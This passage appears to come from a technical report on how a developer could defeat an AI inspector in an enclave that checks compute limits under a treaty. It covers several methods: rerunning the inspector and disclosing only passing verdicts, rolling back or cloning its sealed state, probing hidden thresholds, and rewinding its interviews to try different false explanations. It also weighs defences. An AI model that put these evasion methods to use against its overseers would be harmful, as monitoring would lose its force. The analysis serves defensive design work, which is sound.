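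The order of the answers also affects some models' verdicts and hardly affects others'. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges from nine providers at temperature 0, showing each pair of answers in both orders. They measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from one half. The gap was 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.192 for the small model Qwen 3 8B.

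### How often AI judges reverse a verdict

Several groups have measured what happens when a judge sees identical input again. Their rates differ widely, partly because they count different things.

*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) reports the largest of these repeated-run experiments. Four judges, each fixed to one version and set to temperature 0, went through standard benchmarks ten times. On the two benchmarks where the judge chooses between two answers, the chance that two runs disagreed about a given comparison ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 9.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. It was about 5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the main judge. These rates are lower bounds, because the cloud service may sometimes have returned a stored answer instead of running the model again.

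Yagubyan measured how often a verdict differed from the judge's majority verdict over 50 trials per question. At temperature 1 the average was 13.6%, though the order of the answers also varied between trials. At temperature 0 it fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. The questions were deliberately hard to judge, with two good answers each, so these figures are probably higher than for a typical set.

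Some results are much worse. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), Qwen 3 was the most reliable judge on one benchmark, but it gave the same judgement in all three runs in only 61.3% of cases. Other results look better. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), two small models scored each answer three times and were fully consistent in 97.3% and 92.3% of cases.

These numbers measure how often a judge disagrees with itself across a whole benchmark, not the treaty's *q*, which is the chance that an inspector passes a developer that has broken the limit. The benchmark tasks also differ from the inspector's, which matters because Yagubyan's judges rarely changed their verdicts on knowledge questions but did so much more often on coding and reasoning. An inspector that only adds up declared totals might be very consistent, but deciding whether an unlabelled job was training or testing is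 closer to the coding and reasoning comparisons.

All the judges in these studies were released in March 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may be more consistent. But the 2026 results give no reason to assume that a more capable model is always more consistent. In Ayyagari's tests, the small, cheap Haiku was far more consistent than the larger Sonnet models.

### When runs share their mistakes

The formula for *P* assumed that each run errs independently. In practice, if the inspector misreads a set of logs once, it will probably misread them again, because the same confusing entry is there every time.

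To allow for this, let *p* be the chance of a pass on one particular set of logs. It varies from one set to another, with an average of *q*. The chance of at least one pass is then

$$P_k = 1-\mathbb{E}\big[(1-p)^k\big]$$

where 𝔼 means the average over sets of logs. This is never more than the independent formula gives, and it can be a lot less. Suppose that 80% of violating logs never pass and the other 20% pass half the time. The average *q* is still 0.10. Ten runs now succeed only 20% of the time, compared with 65% before, and no number of further runs can raise that above 20%. A disclosed pass has a likelihood ratio of nearly 5.

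Ayyagari's data look much more like this second case. Gemini 2.5 Pro made 5,000 comparisons on the Arena-Hard benchmark, and its verdict changed at least once over ten runs on only 12.5% of them. On those, about 40% of pairs of runs disagreed. If every comparison had the same small chance of an unusual verdict on each run, the overall disagreement rate would imply that the verdict changed on about 23% of comparisons, and in nearly nine in ten of those, only one run would differ from the rest. In fact, only one run differed in just 26% of the comparisons where the verdict changed, and half of the comparisons where it changed split three to seven or closer.

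Yagubyan found a similar concentration. Fourteen of the 29 questions were almost stable, averaging 2.9% minority verdicts, and the other fifteen averaged 23.6%.

For the treaty, reruns therefore mainly help developers whose logs are borderline, and are of little use when a violation is obvious. If 40% of pairs of runs disagree, the rarer verdict comes up in about 28% of runs. A developer that needed that verdict would have a 96% chance of getting it at least once in ten runs.

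Correlation between runs also weakens the evidence against a developer that cannot show a passing run. A compliant developer may fail every run if something harmless in its logs causes the inspector to err.

A deterministic inspector is the extreme case because it always returns the same verdict on a given input, so *p* is either 0 or 1. Rerunning it gives the developer no other verdict to select. With *q* = 0.10, a tenth of violating logs would still pass, but the likelihood ratio stays at 9.5 however many times the developer runs the inspector. This is a strong reason to remove variation between runs, for instance with a fixed random seed.

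A deterministic inspector can still be inaccurate and pass the same bad logs every time. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, the more consistent of the two small judges agreed less with human ratings. Norman and colleagues found two judges whose verdicts were highly repeatable but strongly biased by the order of the answers.

Determinism also doesn't help if the developer can change the input. A new order of the same five files is a new input and may get a different verdict, so the developer could try all 120 orders. If the inspector uses a model that anyone can download, the developer could do this on a private copy outside the enclave, then run the attested job once with the order that got the best verdict. The partner would receive the only attested report, but the developer would still have chosen the file order to get that verdict.

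### Scores and pass marks

Some inspectors return a number instead of one bit. The developer then chooses the best of *k* scores, and the question is how far the best score lies from the average one. Let *F*(*x*) be the probability that a single score is at most *x*. All *k* independent scores are at most *x* with probability *F*(*x*) multiplied by itself *k* times, and from this it follows that

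$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best of }k]-\mathbb{E}[\text{single score}]=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(x)-F(x)^k\big)\,dx$$

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) use this formula in *The Leaderboard Illusion* to prove that the best score from two or more runs is higher on average than a single score if and only if the scores vary.

If the scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the gain is a fixed number of standard deviations:

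| Runs | Expected gain, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

The gain from rerunning the inspector grows slowly after the first few runs. Suppose the inspector estimates the developer's total compute with a standard deviation of 4 units. The true total is 105 and the limit is 100, so the developer wants a low estimate. A single estimate is at or below 100 about 11% of the time. The lowest of ten estimates averages 98.8, and the lowest of a hundred averages 95. A developer whose true total was 130 would gain almost nothing from reruns, unless the inspector occasionally made much larger errors than a bell curve predicts. The same arithmetic applies when the developer wants a high number.

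The prototype in *Attestable Audits* shows how little variation it takes to matter near a pass mark. Schnabl and colleagues tested a compressed (quantized) Llama model on 500 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark. They did this on three machine configurations:

| Configuration | Score |
|---|---|
| Enclave, four processor cores | 51.4% |
| No enclave, four cores | 52.6% |
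| No enclave, eight cores | 48.6% |

If a regulator had set the pass mark at 52%, the model would have passed once in three attempts. The best and worst scores differ by just 20 questions.

The machines differed and only the first score came from an enclave, so this wasn't a clean test of reruns. Schnabl and colleagues attribute the differences in score to random sampling. But their appendix lists the same random seed for every task, which should have made the random choices repeatable, so rounding differences between the machines may also have contributed. If we nevertheless treat the three scores as draws from one bell curve, its standard deviation is about 2 points, and the best of ten runs would average roughly 54%.

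### A leaderboard that let companies choose

Selective disclosure of AI test results has already happened on Chatbot Arena, a website with a public leaderboard of AI models. Users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into a score for each AI model. By 2025 the ranking strongly influenced how the press and the industry compared AI companies.

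Singh and colleagues studied about two million of these contests, along with leaderboard records covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. The published data left out models that companies were testing in private. To find those, the researchers also collected 5,864 contests from the site itself between January and March 2025, asking the anonymous models who had made them. (Some of the researchers worked at Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard. The paper acknowledges this.)

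"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that companies could test several unreleased versions of a model at once on Chatbot Arena and publish a score only for the one they preferred. Meta had 27 private versions on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google had ten.

To measure the benefit, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's own models. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. They then submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. They also ran a simulation, but the paper is inconsistent about its result. One passage gives a gain of about 100 points from ten versions, and another gives about 50 points from twenty.

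The operators disputed much of this. According to LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, the rules on private testing had been public since March 2024, and any provider could submit as many versions as capacity allowed. LMArena put the gain from selection at about 11 points after 50 versions and 3,000 votes. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, they objected that the simulation's result depended entirely on a variance the researchers had picked. They added that it confused choosing a lucky score with choosing a model that really is better, and that the second is part of what a benchmark is for.

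The objection about variance is fair and agrees with the arithmetic above, where the gain is always a multiple of the standard deviation. The distinction between luck and quality is also sound, but it applies only to the two versions of the larger model, not to the identical copies. LMArena replied that the identical copies' scores had overlapping confidence intervals, so the difference was ordinary statistical noise. That is probably true, but a company exploits this noise when it submits many copies and publishes the best score.

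LMArena's best argument is that a lucky score drifts back towards the true one, because the site keeps collecting votes on a model after its release and the company cannot choose among those votes. LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* of May 2025 still allowed companies to test multiple versions privately, but if a company had tested more than ten in parallel, the published score would be marked "provisional" until 2,000 fresh votes had come in. The site is now called Arena, and its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, treats the score of any anonymously tested model as preliminary until enough fresh votes arrive. Under rules last updated in April 2026, Arena also requires a company that wants a score ready at launch to confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release.

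Fresh votes work for Arena because Arena runs the test. The treaty partner can ask for a fresh verdict every month, but the developer runs that job too and can again choose which verdict to show. With *q* = 0.10 and ten independent hidden runs a month, a violator would pass all twelve months of a year less than 1% of the time, so monthly requests would be useful. With 29 runs a month, it would pass all twelve 56% of the time.

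Singh and colleagues recommended that the leaderboard permanently publish every result, including those of private versions, and limit how many versions a company can test at once. Arena could do both because every test takes place on its own site, but in the treaty example only the developer knows how many times the inspector ran.

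## Restoring or copying the inspector's saved state

An inspector that kept a record of its earlier runs would be harder to cheat by rerunning, because it could detect that the developer had submitted the same logs before and reject them. But after a restart, the inspector has only the information in its sealed state, a file that the developer stores.

### A genuine file from the wrong month

Rollback needs little more than a backup copy. In the treaty example it takes six steps:

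1. In March the inspector finishes a job with the running total at 60 units. It encrypts the total and hands the developer the resulting file, version 7 of its state.
2. In April a new log adds 35 units. The inspector seals the new total of 95 as version 8, and the developer stores this file beside version 7.
3. The developer stops the enclave and starts it again from the same image.
4. The new enclave asks the processor for the sealing key. It runs the same code on the same chip, so it receives the same key as in March.
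5. The developer supplies version 7. The file decrypts correctly, because the inspector did write it and nobody has changed it since.
6. The inspector carries on from 60.

Successful decryption proves where the file came from, but not that it is the inspector's latest. The version number doesn't settle this, because an enclave that reads "version 7" has no record of whether a version 8 was written. A date in the file wouldn't either, because a file from March would still be the latest if the inspector had been idle since then.

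A challenge doesn't show whether the inspector was started from an old saved state. If the partner sends a new number in June and the developer starts the inspector from March's file, the report contains June's number and passes every test of freshness, even though the new verdict relies on the inspector's memory from March.

Kisand and Randmets (2025) note in *An Overview of Vulnerabilities and Mitigations of Intel SGX and Intel TDX Applications* that Intel's newer TDX has no sealing function. An inspector in a TDX machine would have to get its encryption key from elsewhere, perhaps a key server. An old copy of its saved state would still open unless the server also tracked the latest version.

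### What the inspector forgets

The running total is the obvious thing to erase, but an AI inspector might store other information too. Suppose that in April it found an unlabelled job that looked like training, gave the developer the benefit of the doubt, and made a note to look for the resulting model in later logs. Rolling the inspector back to March would erase that note, even if the developer couldn't read it.

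The saved state might also be used to enforce a limit on appeals. Suppose the treaty lets the developer appeal once a year against an "exceeded" verdict by adding a written explanation and having the inspector read the logs again. The inspector records in its state that the developer has used its appeal. If the developer restores the state saved before the appeal, it can appeal again with a better explanation. Repeated appeals then benefit the developer in the same way as repeated runs.

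A third possibility is a limit of a few yes-or-no questions that the partner may put to the inspector each year. The limit protects the developer, because every answer reveals a little about the logs. The developer has no obvious reason to roll back the count of questions, but if the count is stored in the same file as the running total, rolling back the total also rolls back the count.

### How many secrets a reset can release

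A series of *k* yes-or-no answers has at most 2^*k* possible patterns. However cleverly the partner chooses its questions, the answers therefore carry at most *k* bits of information about the secret data *X*:

$$I(X;\,A_1,\dots,A_k)\le k$$

The partner can reach this maximum by halving the range each time. To measure the developer's largest training run, it would ask whether the run used more than half the possible amount of compute, then ask about the middle of whichever half remains. Five questions narrow the answer to 1/32 of the original range, and twenty narrow it to about a millionth.

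With *r* rollbacks, an allowance of *L* questions becomes (*r* + 1)*L*. If a developer restores the same old file three times to hide some compute, it raises an allowance of five questions to twenty. The partner may also learn about the rollback if it keeps its own count, because the inspector would accept a sixth question only if somebody had restored an old state.

The developer could avoid the leak by counting the questions itself, because every message to the enclave passes through the developer's machines. That would not protect it from an employee or intruder who controls the host and secretly works for the partner, since that person could reset the limit as often as the partner liked.

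How much information a reset leaks depends on who chooses the questions. If the question is always "was the limit kept?" and the inspector is deterministic, asking a hundred times about the same logs reveals no more than asking once. If the verdict varies from run to run, the share of "kept" verdicts shows roughly how close the case was, but this leaks much less than unrestricted questions could.

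The enclave may hold the partner's secrets as well, such as a hidden threshold above which the inspector treats an unlabelled job as training. Because the developer chooses the inputs here, it could submit a job of one size, see the verdict, restore the old state and try another size. Once it knew the threshold, it could split its real jobs into pieces that stay below it.

Some blockchains, which are shared records kept by many computers, run their programs inside enclaves to keep customers' data private, and blockchain research has examined this kind of attack closely. *ODYSSEY* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an auction with secret bids, run on a computer that one of the bidders controls. The bidder enters a bid, sees whether it beats the highest so far, restarts the enclave and tries a slightly higher bid, until it finds one that barely wins. With a million possible prices,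 the bidder could find that bid in about 20 attempts by halving the range each time.

Secret Network, a blockchain that runs programs in SGX enclaves, had a market value of about $200 million in February 2023. *SGXonerated* (Jean-Louis, Li and colleagues, 2024) reported that it had no defence against replay or rollback, so a host could run transactions in any order, whether or not they appeared on the public record. The researchers' demonstration tool revealed individual account balances and the amount of each transfer without breaking the enclave. They helped the network's developers add defences against replay. Secret Network's documentation now warns programmers about such attacks, using the example of the "millionaire's problem", in which two people want to find out who is richer without revealing their wealth. An attacker who can replay the comparison can work out the other person's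 exact wealth.

### Two histories from one state

Rollback reuses an old file after the inspector's state has advanced. The developer can get much the same result by cloning the inspector, without using an old file.

Write *F*(*S*, *x*) for the state the inspector reaches when it starts from state *S* and reads log *x*. In the earlier example, with a total of *S*₀ = 60 and two logs *a* and *b* of 30 units each, an honest developer gives both logs to one inspector:

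$$F(F(S_0,a),b)=120$$

A dishonest one arranges for each log to meet the starting state separately:

$$F(S_0,a)=90 \qquad F(S_0,b)=90$$

It can do this by using two clones, or by reading *a*, rolling back to *S*₀ and then reading *b*. Both methods produce a *fork*, which is a pair of histories that are each valid but cannot both be complete. *The Quantum State Continuity Problem and Temporal Enforcement Against Fork Attacks* (2026) defines a fork attack as creating "multiple valid future executions from a single authenticated past". Each branch can have valid signatures and pass attestation.

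Rollback and cloning need different defences because they load the saved state at different times. Suppose some mechanism made the inspector accept only the latest file. Rollback would fail, since *S*₀ is out of date once the inspector has read *a*. But two clones that start together would both load *S*₀ while it is still the latest file. *No Forking Way* (Briongos and Soriente, 2023) points out that the clones must run at the same time under such a mechanism, between two updates of the state. If the developer started the second clone after the first had finished, it would load 90 and correctly reach 120.

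Comparing the branches can reveal a fork. If every report included a hash of the inspector's starting state, the partner would see that two "kept" verdicts began from the same 60 units. The check would work in this example because the developer declared both training runs and so has to show both verdicts. It would not catch a developer that uses the extra branches as rehearsals and shows only one of them.

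Briongos and Soriente distinguish *live* cloning, which copies a running program and its memory, from *non-live* cloning, which copies only the code and the saved files. SGX is designed to prevent live cloning, because the hardware ties each encrypted page of memory to one enclave. It does not prevent non-live cloning on the same machine. The developer can start as many copies as the machine has room for, every copy can open the same sealed file, and Intel acknowledges that nothing in the hardware distinguishes them. A clone on a different chip could run the code but not open the file, because the sealing key would be different.

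A live copy would be more dangerous than a non-live clone because it would include any keys that the inspector had generated in memory, whereas a non-live clone has to generate its own. If the partner requires all verdicts to be signed with one session key, it can therefore detect a non-live clone. It would also detect any restart, so an ordinary power failure would end the arrangement. Sealing the key would let the inspector recover it after a restart, but every clone could then unseal it too.

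### A survey of 72 applications

Software designers have paid more attention to rollback than to clones. *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* (Briongos, Karame and colleagues, 2026) examined 72 SGX applications and found that clones could defeat 14 of them. The study, which extends results published in 2023, took its applications from two large public lists of SGX papers and open-source projects. The researchers left out software libraries and general frameworks, because a clone attack needs a particular running program. They also left out projects without adequate design documents, which were 55 of the 148 in the categories they considered.

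For each application, they read the published description and checked, among other things, whether the application sealed any state. They called an application vulnerable only if an attacker could exploit its state in a meaningful way beyond stopping the program.

The 14 vulnerable applications fall into three classes:

| What the application does | Vulnerable applications | What clones let the host do |
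|---|---|---|
| Stores data, with its security records only in memory | 5 | Show different users different versions of the data |
| Stores data and seals its records to disk | 7 | Produce several valid versions of the saved state |
| Hides which user sent which request | 2 | Separate the users and link requests to them |

Aria is a database that keeps its security records in memory. The host starts two copies and connects one customer to each. Both customers save a value under the same name and receive a confirmation. When one customer reads the value back, they get the value they saved and never learn of the other's. Neither can tell from attestation that there are two databases. An inspector that kept its running total in memory would have the same weakness, because each clone would keep a separate total.

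BI-SGX, which lets researchers run calculations on other people's private data, seals its records. An earlier study found that the host could answer a request for one item with another, and proposed numbering the items with a monotonic counter, a protected number that can only go up. Briongos and colleagues showed that two clones defeat this fix. Suppose the counter stands at 7. The host pauses each clone after it raises the counter, so the counter reaches 9 before either clone reads it. Both then read 9 and seal different items under that number. A researcher who asks for item 9 can receive either. BI-SGX's developers agreed to consider clones in later releases.

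With the inspector, the same race could produce two sealed totals with the same version number. Three of the 14 vulnerable applications already used monotonic counters, and the other 11 had no protection against forks.

PrivaTube, a video service, hides who is watching what by sending many users' requests through one enclave. If the host gives each user a separate clone of the enclave, it can tell what each user is watching from the videos their clone requests. This would matter for a treaty if one inspector combined several companies' logs and published only the total, because a host that gave each company its own clone could learn the separate figures.

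Seven of the 14 applications seal no state. They have no saved files to roll back, but they are still vulnerable to cloning.

About a fifth of the sample was vulnerable, but this isn't an estimate for enclave software in general, because many of the entries are research prototypes, all of them use SGX, and most of the projects had no complete public code. Databases were vulnerable most often, in nine of 14 cases. None of the seven machine-learning applications was vulnerable, but the treaty's inspector is more like the databases, because its verdict depends on a total that it updates from one job to the next.

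### Detecting a clone through the cache

Briongos and Soriente also built a defence, CloneBuster, that lets an enclave detect its own clones without help from another machine. It relies on the *cache*, a small, fast memory that the programs on a processor share. The cache is divided into groups of slots, and an item's memory address determines which group it can go into. When a group is full, new data replaces old data.

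An enclave with CloneBuster fills slots in certain groups with its own data, then repeatedly reads the data and times each reading. Its clones run the same code, so they use the same groups. In the recommended setting, each enclave fills 12 of the 16 slots in a group, so two enclaves cannot both fit. Each pushes out the other's data, which then takes longer to read. If too many of, say, 1,024 consecutive readings are slow, the enclave concludes that it has a clone.

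The host's operating system chooses where in memory the enclave's data goes, so it might try to put two clones in different groups. It controls four of the relevant address bits, which lets it choose among 16 groups, so CloneBuster watches all 16. A simulation showed that if CloneBuster watched fewer, the operating system could keep two clones from ever sharing a group.

In tests, CloneBuster's F1 score, which combines missed clones and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect detector, was 0.999 on an otherwise idle machine and 0.994 while a video encoder used the cache heavily. Against the attack on BI-SGX, with the encoder running, it missed 0.04% of clones and raised a false alarm 0.15% of the time. CloneBuster slowed programs by about 4 to 5%.

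These error rates would still be a problem for an AI inspector. On the test machine, a window of 1,024 readings took about an eighth of a millisecond, so a two-hour job would contain nearly 60 million windows. Even on an idle machine, the false-alarm rate was 0.2% per window, which would mean more than 100,000 false alarms in one job. The inspector could instead run CloneBuster only during a short critical step. For example, it could finish reading the logs, then turn CloneBuster on while it loads the running total, adds the new amount and seals the result. That might work if something else prevented rollback.

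The larger difficulty is that Briongos and Soriente designed CloneBuster for an attacker who has taken over a cloud machine's operating system, not for a malicious cloud provider. CloneBuster needs the processor's exact cache layout, and they assume a provider would not risk its reputation by lying about it. The developer under the treaty owns the machine and might take that risk. An attacker could also slow down the part of the program that serves as a clock, so that slow readings look fast. The researchers think they could detect this, but the published version does not. They also leave open whether the method catches every pattern of occasional interruptions.

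Watching the cache cannot detect rollback, or clones on another machine, which use a different cache. A host can also deliberately cause a false alarm by filling the watched slots. The false alarm creates no fork, but it stops the inspector, which may suit a developer that expects a bad verdict.

CloneBuster is also built for SGX, but a large AI inspector would probably run in a confidential virtual machine. Two such machines cannot detect each other, and Gloria Z notes that the second need not be a clone, since it might run a different model or no monitoring at all. An inspector that correctly reads the first machine's logs would find nothing wrong. In a data centre with 10,000 AI chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, an operator who diverted 1% of the capacity could reach 10²⁴ operations, the strict threshold in one proposed treaty, in roughly 100 days.

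### Old permissions with new secrets

If the inspector's state consists of several files, the developer can restore only some of them, instead of the whole state, and leave the others up to date. Fabric Private Chaincode shows what this can achieve. It extends Hyperledger Fabric, software that lets a group of companies run a blockchain together. It runs the group's programs in SGX enclaves but stores the programs' encrypted data in an ordinary database on each company's computer.

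The weakness has been known since *Blockchain and Trusted Computing* (2018) explained that a malicious member could break confidentiality by resetting an enclave and changing the order of operations. Yang and colleagues trace the problem to Fabric's design, in which the enclave runs a transaction before the group has fixed its place in the order.

In *Revisiting Rollbacks on Smart Contracts in TEE-protected Private Blockchains*, Lew, Torres and colleagues built a working example, a vault called Secret Keeper that stores a list of authorized users and a secret as two database entries. Alice removes Bob from the list and stores a new secret. Bob then requests the secret with the help of a company that runs one of the computers. That computer gives the enclave the old list, which still includes Bob, together with the new secret. Both entries decrypt correctly, so the enclave finds Bob on the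 list and returns the secret to him.

Lew and colleagues call this a *selective rollback*. A *full rollback*, in which every entry is equally old, is harmless in their setting. Bob would get only the old secret, which he had been entitled to see, and the rest of the group would reject any change based on outdated data.

They compared three repairs in a test with 30,000 requests:

| Repair | Lines of trusted code added | Speed compared with no protection |
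|---|---|---|
| Store all entries as a single bundle | 141 | 64%, still falling |
| Run another enclave that tracks every entry's version | 6,862 | 65% |
| Check entries against a hash of the database, collected from several members | 534 | 97% |

The test ran on a laptop that simulated SGX, with artificial network delays, so the speeds are only a rough guide. The hash method also assumes that most members are honest.

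An inspector's state could easily have the same weakness. Suppose one file lists the topics the partner may ask about, another holds the inspector's findings, and the developer has just removed a sensitive topic from the list. An insider who restores only the old list could let the partner ask about that topic while the inspector still has its latest findings. Saving everything in one file would prevent insiders from mixing old and new files this way, and would add little overhead if the inspector saves its state only a few times a day.

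However, the bundle doesn't stop a full rollback, which is a problem for the treaty. Fabric can tolerate one because other companies hold copies of the true record. No one else holds a copy of the record kept by the developer's inspector, so when the inspector resumes from 60 units, there is nothing to check it against.

(Briongos and colleagues' table marks both rollback and cloning as "not applicable" to Private Chaincode, which is hard to square with this attack. The entry doesn't affect their count of 14, which concerns only clones, but a survey based largely on published descriptions may have missed other cases.)

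### Doing without saved files

The inspector could save nothing and instead add up all the logs since January each time, which would leave no old total to restore. The work would grow over the year, and the partner would have to check that each month's logs still contained those of the month before. The inspector would also lose its notes and its limits on questions and appeals. *What are TEE-based Blokchains?* points out that enclaves without saved state remain open to selective rerunning on clones.

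Alternatively, the developer could leave one enclave running all year with the total in its memory. The partner would accept only verdicts signed with that enclave's session key, so it would notice a restart. This depends on the hardware to keep the memory secret and to prevent anyone from replacing its contents with an older copy.

Older SGX processors detected when someone put an earlier encrypted value back in memory, and the machine then stopped until somebody restarted it. But their enclaves had about 128 megabytes of protected memory, far too little for a capable language model. According to Kisand and Randmets, Intel's newer memory encryption, which SGX and TDX now share, protects memory integrity against software attacks but leaves hardware replay out of scope.

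BadRAM and Battering RAM demonstrated that an attacker with physical access to a machine could get the processor to accept earlier contents of encrypted memory as current. A developer under the treaty might use such an attack to return a running inspector to an earlier total, or to make an appeal it has already used available again. The inspector would not restart and its session key would not change, so the partner would see neither sign of the rollback. The attack takes much more skill than swapping a file, but a developer with its own data centre has the necessary access. It may not need a defective chip, since a processor that was never designed to detect hardware replay can permit it while working as intended.

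## Rewinding an inspector during questioning

The developer can also restore the inspector partway through a job, which is most useful if the inspector asks questions. Suppose the inspector finds ten large unlabelled jobs in the logs and asks the developer's staff, in writing, what each one was for. It follows up on weak answers and returns "kept" only if it accepts all ten explanations. *Rewinding* means returning the inspector to an earlier point in this conversation and giving it a different answer.

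### Trying a second answer

Rewinding takes four steps:

1. The inspector asks why an unlabelled job ran on 4,000 chips for nine days. The developer saves the inspector's state at this point.
2. The staff answer that the job was a hardware test. The inspector asks for the test results, which do not exist.
3. The developer stops the inspector and restores the saved state.
4. The staff answer the original question again, this time calling the job a failed experiment whose output they deleted. The inspector accepts this and moves on.

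The hardware later signs a report on a conversation that contains only the accepted answer. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes the same attack on AI agents in general, in which the operator of a protected machine restores an earlier checkpoint and gives the enclave different inputs.

The developer needs a way to return the inspector to the first step. Staff may take hours to find an answer, so a practical inspector might seal its conversation after each question and shut down until the reply arrives. The developer could then restore the sealed file, as it did with the running total. If the inspector stays in memory, a physical attack on that memory might work instead. If the inspector is deterministic, the developer needs no saved state, because a fresh enclave given the same logs and the same early answers will reach the same question. A fixed random seed therefore makes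 rewinding easier, even though it removes the benefit of rerunning an identical job.

The inspector cannot detect the rewinding on its own, because restoring it to an earlier state erases its record of the rejected answer. A reliable clock would show that the answer took a long time, but honest staff are slow too. As with reruns, every branch of the conversation can contain the partner's challenge.

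### Rewinding compared with rerunning

A developer that reruns the whole job needs the inspector to accept all ten answers in a single attempt. With rewinding, the developer can keep each accepted answer and work on the next.

Suppose a two-hour job consists of ten questions, each taking 12 minutes including the answer, and the developer answers every one with a false explanation. The inspector accepts each explanation half the time, independently of the others, and its next question reveals whether it did. A single run then passes with probability 1/2¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. Suppose also that the developer has two hours and a machine with room for ten enclaves.

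If it uses the enclaves for ten complete runs, its chance of at least one pass is

$$1-\big(1-2^{-10}\big)^{10}\approx 1\%$$

If it rewinds, all ten enclaves open the same saved state at each question and try ten different answers, and the developer continues from one that worked. Its chance of getting through all ten questions is

$$\big(1-2^{-10}\big)^{10}\approx 99\%$$

The difference is just as large with a single enclave and no deadline. For *m* questions and an acceptance rate of *p*, the average number of answers the developer has to give is

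$$\frac{p^{-m}-1}{1-p}\ \text{ when rerunning}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{m}{p}\ \text{ when rewinding}$$

In this example, the developer needs an average of 2,046 answers with reruns, even if it abandons each rerun at the first rejected answer, but only 20 with rewinding. An eleventh question would roughly double the number of answers needed with reruns but add only two with rewinding. A longer interview is therefore a good defence against reruns but does little against rewinding.

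Rewinding also lets the developer answer early questions knowing what the inspector will ask later. Suppose the staff say in answer 2 that a cluster was idle in May, and question 7 asks for May's electricity bill, which shows that the cluster was running. The developer can return to question 2 and give an answer that matches the bill. Reruns also reveal questions, but an inspector that samples its words anew each time may ask different ones in the next run.

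*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which aimed to make agents more useful, provides some evidence that going back partway is more efficient. It let agents return to an earlier point in an engineering task with notes on what had failed. With both models tested, these agents completed more tasks than agents that restarted from the beginning with similar notes. Those agents decided for themselves when to go back, whereas under the treaty the developer decides, and only the developer remembers the failed attempts.

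Real interviews would be less favourable to the developer than this example. Some jobs may have no innocent explanation that the inspector would accept, in which case rewinding would not help. The developer also sees only the inspector's messages, not its private reasoning, and so may misjudge which answers worked.

The inspector could exploit this by asking ten fixed questions, reacting to none of the answers and revealing only the final verdict. The developer would then learn only whether the whole set had passed, and would probably need hundreds of attempts again. But the inspector would have to give up follow-up questions, which are a large part of the reason for using an AI inspector.

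### Proofs that survive a reset

Cryptographers have studied a cleaner version of this problem for more than 25 years. In a *zero-knowledge proof*, a prover convinces a verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. For example, the prover might claim that 23 is a square modulo 77, meaning that some number multiplied by itself leaves a remainder of 23 when divided by 77. The prover knows such a number, *x* = 10, and wants to keep it secret. (With numbers this small anyone could find it by trial, but real proofs use numbers hundreds of digits long.) One round goes as follows:

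1. The prover picks a random number *r*, say 3, and sends its square, 9.
2. The verifier tosses a coin.
3. On heads the prover reveals *r*, which is 3. On tails it reveals *xr*, which is 30.
4. The verifier checks that 3² is 9, or that 30² and 23 × 9 leave the same remainder. Both leave 53.

Neither reply alone reveals *x*. But a verifier who can reset the prover and make it reuse the same *r* can ask for heads once and tails once, then divide 30 by 3 to find *x*. Canetti, Goldreich and colleagues (2000), in *Resettable Zero-Knowledge*, use this protocol to show why the zero-knowledge proofs known at the time failed under resets. They were thinking partly of smart cards, which an attacker can often reset by cutting the power.

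Their definition fixes the prover's random choices once and lets a dishonest verifier restart the prover as many times as its running time allows. The proof is *resettable zero-knowledge* if, for every efficient verifier of this kind, an efficient program without the secret could produce output that nobody can feasibly tell apart from the verifier's. This means the verifier learns nothing it could not have computed alone. Like the inspector, each copy of the prover is unaware of the other conversations and "of having been cloned".

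Canetti and colleagues proved that such proofs exist for every statement in NP, the class of statements whose proofs a computer can check quickly, assuming that the discrete logarithm, a standard problem in number theory, is hard. They also found that if a verifier can break a proof's secrecy by questioning several clones of the prover side by side, it can also do so by repeatedly resetting one prover, though using clones saves time.

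A *proof of knowledge*, which shows that the prover knows a secret, cannot hide that secret from a verifier who can reset the prover. Its definition requires that someone able to rewind the prover could extract the secret. This affected many login schemes for smart cards, and Bellare et al. (2001) examined such schemes against attackers who can rewind a card to an earlier point in a login and continue from there.

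In the treaty interview, the developer is the prover and the inspector is the verifier, so the danger is that a dishonest prover could reset the verifier. *Resettably-Sound Zero-Knowledge and its Applications* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2001) addresses this case. A protocol is *resettably sound* if no efficient prover has more than a negligible chance of getting a false statement accepted, even when it can restart the verifier many times with the same random choices.

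The square protocol fails this test as well. A prover with no secret can pass a round if it knows the coin toss in advance. For heads, it sends *r*² as usual. For tails, it picks a number *s*, sends *s*² divided by 23, and then reveals *s*. If the two sides play 40 rounds at once, with 40 numbers and then 40 coin tosses, a prover without the secret has about one chance in a trillion of passing. But if it can reset the verifier, it can see the 40 results, reset, and send numbers prepared for those results.

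The remedy is to make the coins depend on the conversation. The verifier keeps a secret key *K* and computes

$$\text{coins}=F_K(\text{conversation so far})$$

where *F* is a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. If the prover sends the same numbers after a reset, it gets the same coins and learns nothing new. If it changes even one number, it gets 40 unrelated coins, so each reset is only another trillion-to-one bluff. A million resets would succeed less than once in a million attempts.

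This depends on the verifier tossing the coins together. If it tossed one coin per round for 40 rounds, a bluffing prover could rewind each round until the coin matched its guess. That would take two tries per round on average, or 80 in all. The ten-question interview was easy to beat for the same reason. Barak and colleagues use the technique for protocols with a fixed number of rounds in which the verifier sends only random strings.

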